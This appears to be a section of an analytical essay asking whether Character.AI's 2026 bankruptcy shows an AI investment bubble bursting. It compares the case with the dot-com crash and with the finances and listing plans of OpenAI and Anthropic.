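The dates make a direct link unlikely. Character Technologies hired an investment bank in August 2025, and the bank gave up a year later without finding a usable offer. Holtec did not postpone its listing until September 17, 2026. Character Technologies signed its agreements with Disney the next day, so the two companies must have been negotiating before Holtec's postponement.

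Investors were very willing to fund AI that year. Private investors valued Firmus at A$1.85 billion in September 2025 and at about A$15 billion in August 2026, according to 虎嗅网. A fund of newly listed companies rose 42% in the second quarter of 2026. If investors turned Character.AI down in those conditions, the reason was very probably specific to the company.

Weak stock market listings could still have affected the company indirectly. Venture capital investors get their money back when a startup lists or someone buys it. Many new technology shares had fallen in 2025, so an investor considering Character.AI could reasonably have doubted that a listing would pay off. But the same doubt applied to every other AI startup, and many still raised money.

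The price at the bankruptcy auction was so low, at about six months' revenue, that it probably depended more on the app's own losses than on the stock market. On November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, investors sold AI, chip and data centre shares heavily, according to *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The sell-off might also have lowered the auction price, since the company named its opening bidder for the platform nine days later. However, technology shares recovered some of their losses on November 6, and the winning cash bid was more than double the opening one.

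The AI boom may have hurt Character.AI more than any retreat did. Epoch AI found that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, which presumably kept rental prices high. If other companies had cut their AI spending a year earlier, Character.AI might have paid less for compute, its largest cost.

The company did not list a shortage of investment among the causes it gave the court. It came closest to blaming conditions in its industry when it said that AI entertainment "has proven to be costly to develop and grow", according to Bot Mutiny.

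### The argument that a bubble is bursting

Jason Koebler of 404 Media calls the bankruptcy one of the "first dominos to fall in the long-foreseen AI bubble" and writes that it happened just as critics of AI had predicted. In a bubble, investors push prices far above what businesses can earn, and prices collapse when investors stop expecting profits.

According to this account, a company first attracts users with a service that costs more to run than they pay, and covers the difference with investors' money. When it needs to reduce its losses, it makes the service worse. 404 Media had interpreted the changes that angered users in May as this second stage. Koebler argues that these changes failed and that the company then reached the limits of its business.

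The argument also applies to larger companies because they too spend heavily on compute. Bot Mutiny summarizes Koebler as arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic differ from Character.AI mainly in being able to keep raising money. If so, they would also go bankrupt once investors stopped funding them.

Much of this fits Character.AI's accounts. Koebler is also right that cash mattered, because the money the company sought in 2025 would probably have saved it.

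But Koebler is too dismissive of the company's attempts to save itself. Advertising, cheaper models and other changes cut its monthly loss by about two-fifths in a year. These changes came too late, and the company started from too weak a position, but it was not a business that would lose more money whatever it did.

Investors decide whether to fund a company partly by looking at how fast its revenue is growing, how much it loses and who might sue it. Even in its best month, Character.AI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned, and in 2025 the ratio was much worse.

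### Did Character.AI knock anything else over?

When one company's failure causes others to fail in a financial crisis, it's usually because its lenders and investors lose money. They then have less to put into other companies, or become afraid to invest it.

Character.AI's failure did very little damage of this kind. The venture capitalists who funded its growth had already sold their shares at a profit in the 2024 Google deal. The employees who owned the company afterwards lost most of the value of their shares, but they were not funding other AI startups. The largest unsecured creditor was Google, which can easily absorb a $4 million loss.

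The bankruptcy also posed little threat to the company's suppliers. Character.AI was spending about $84 million a year on compute, a small amount in an industry where one data centre operator had tried to raise $5 billion. The new owner will also need compute if it keeps the app running.

AI companies had also gone bankrupt before without setting off a collapse. In June 2024, *The Future Of AI May Lead Straight To Bankruptcy Court* (Archer, 2024) reported a growing number of such bankruptcies, which experts thought might be the "tip of the iceberg". One of the companies was Babylon Health, which had promised medical diagnoses by AI and had once been worth $4 billion, four times Character.AI's valuation in 2023. Investment in AI continued to grow for at least two more years. A well-known failure is therefore weak evidence of a bubble, though there may still be one.

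Other commentators attributed the bankruptcy to the company's own problems. Ruwitch (2026), in *An AI chatbot files for bankruptcy*, asked whether the case was a bad sign for the industry but linked the filing to legal challenges and the loss of top talent. Katz McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, focused on the Google deal, in which the company lost its founders. Few other AI companies have faced both legal challenges and a loss of top talent.

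The Chinese games writer 何北航 goes further and blames the product. In 虎嗅网's *从Character.AI 的破产，聊聊AI陪伴与二次元* (2026), he argues that people often blame a whole market for one company's poor execution. In 2023, he tested a popular Character.AI version of Hu Tao, a character from the game *Genshin Impact*. It recited facts about her mechanically, with none of her mischief, and answered questions about things she could not have known. He points out that games such as *Genshin Impact* have long made money from players' attachment to characters, using artwork, voice actors and detailed fictional worlds.

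He is right that people will pay for a relationship with a fictional character, and the profits reported by the maker of Zeta support this. His explanation of the bankruptcy is less convincing. A test from 2023 can't show how good the models were three years later, and people who found the characters lifeless are unlikely to have talked to them for two hours a day. Many users liked the product but used it heavily without paying.

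### How does autumn 2026 compare with the dot-com crash?

The failed listings are better evidence for a bubble than Character.AI's bankruptcy, because they show what investors would pay for several businesses at about the same time. 虎嗅网 compares them with the collapse of internet shares in 2000. Companies withdrew or delayed 20 US listings in the first quarter of that year and 85 in the second. Eighteen companies planned to list in one week that April, but by midweek only one had done so on schedule.

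The search engine AltaVista was among the companies that delayed their listings. It had about 19 million visitors in December 2000 and was the eleventh most visited site in the United States, but it never reached the stock market. AltaVista is a closer match for Character.AI than Firmus or Oura is, because AltaVista and Character.AI both had very large audiences that did not earn them enough money. But AltaVista lost its chance to list because the whole market fell just before its planned listing.

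There were far fewer withdrawals in autumn 2026 than in 2000, and they took place in several countries. They also came before any collapse in share prices, whereas those in 2000 came after one. The article concludes that the 2026 withdrawals are not enough to show that an AI bubble is bursting, only that investors had become less willing to pay in advance for growth.

Companies could also still raise money in other ways. *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Firmus turned to private investors, and that other companies in Asia and the Pacific were speeding up their AI construction when Firmus withdrew its IPO. In a general retreat from AI, private investors and lenders would have become scarce too.

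### Are the leading AI companies in the same position?

OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger and are growing quickly, but that does not show they are profitable. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put their combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. OpenAI put its own annualized revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report cited in AFP's *OpenAI revenue gap report rattles AI stocks* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI's revenue in one hour is more than Character.AI's was in its best month.

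Annualized revenue leaves out costs. Character.AI's was also at its highest ever two months before the company filed for bankruptcy. A company with revenue of $50 billion and costs of $60 billion would need another $10 billion a year from investors, far more than Character.AI ever needed.

Revenue is a better sign when each sale covers its cost. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a company that earns more from each reply than it spends producing it can eventually pay for the training by selling more replies. Character.AI lost money on its average free user, so attracting more free users would have increased its losses.

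A consumer app's failure is weak evidence about AI sales to businesses. A business that uses AI to write software can compare the bill with the working hours saved. It often pays by usage, so the AI company's revenue rises along with its costs, whereas Character.AI users usually paid nothing extra for chatting longer. Business software also doesn't involve teenagers forming attachments to chatbots, which led to Character.AI's most serious lawsuits.

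Selling to businesses does not guarantee a profit either. MiniMax, the maker of Talkie, gets most of its revenue from businesses and developers but still loses a great deal of money. Some business customers are startups that pay their AI bills with investors' money. If investors stopped funding them, the leading AI companies would lose part of their revenue, which is a more plausible cause of a general collapse than the failure of a companion app.

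There were some signs of doubt about the leading companies too. AI shares fell after the report on OpenAI's revenue, presumably because investors had hoped for more. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already ruled out a listing that year, giving safety as its priority. Geo News' *OpenAI shelves public listing amid increasing warnings* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company felt no pressure to go public. OpenAI would also have had reason to say this if it feared a poor reception. But it made the decision before the other postponements in the table, and it could wait as long as private investors kept supporting it.

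Anthropic had made a securities filing in October but had not yet listed in early November. Before the midterm elections, traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put the chance that it would list in 2026 at nearly 90%. They lowered it to under 60% afterwards, and some potential investors doubted that the company could reach the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to 钛媒体.

If Todd's count and OpenAI's figure are comparable, Anthropic's annualized revenue was at least $50 billion in July, and a $1.5 trillion valuation would be at most 30 times that. Character.AI had hoped for a valuation of 33 times its revenue in 2025. Investors who pay such prices are counting on years of growth, so Anthropic's shares could fall a long way even if its business remained healthy. Anthropic's listing would be a much better test of the bubble argument than Character.AI's bankruptcy, because it would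 show what investors will pay for one of the strongest companies in the industry.
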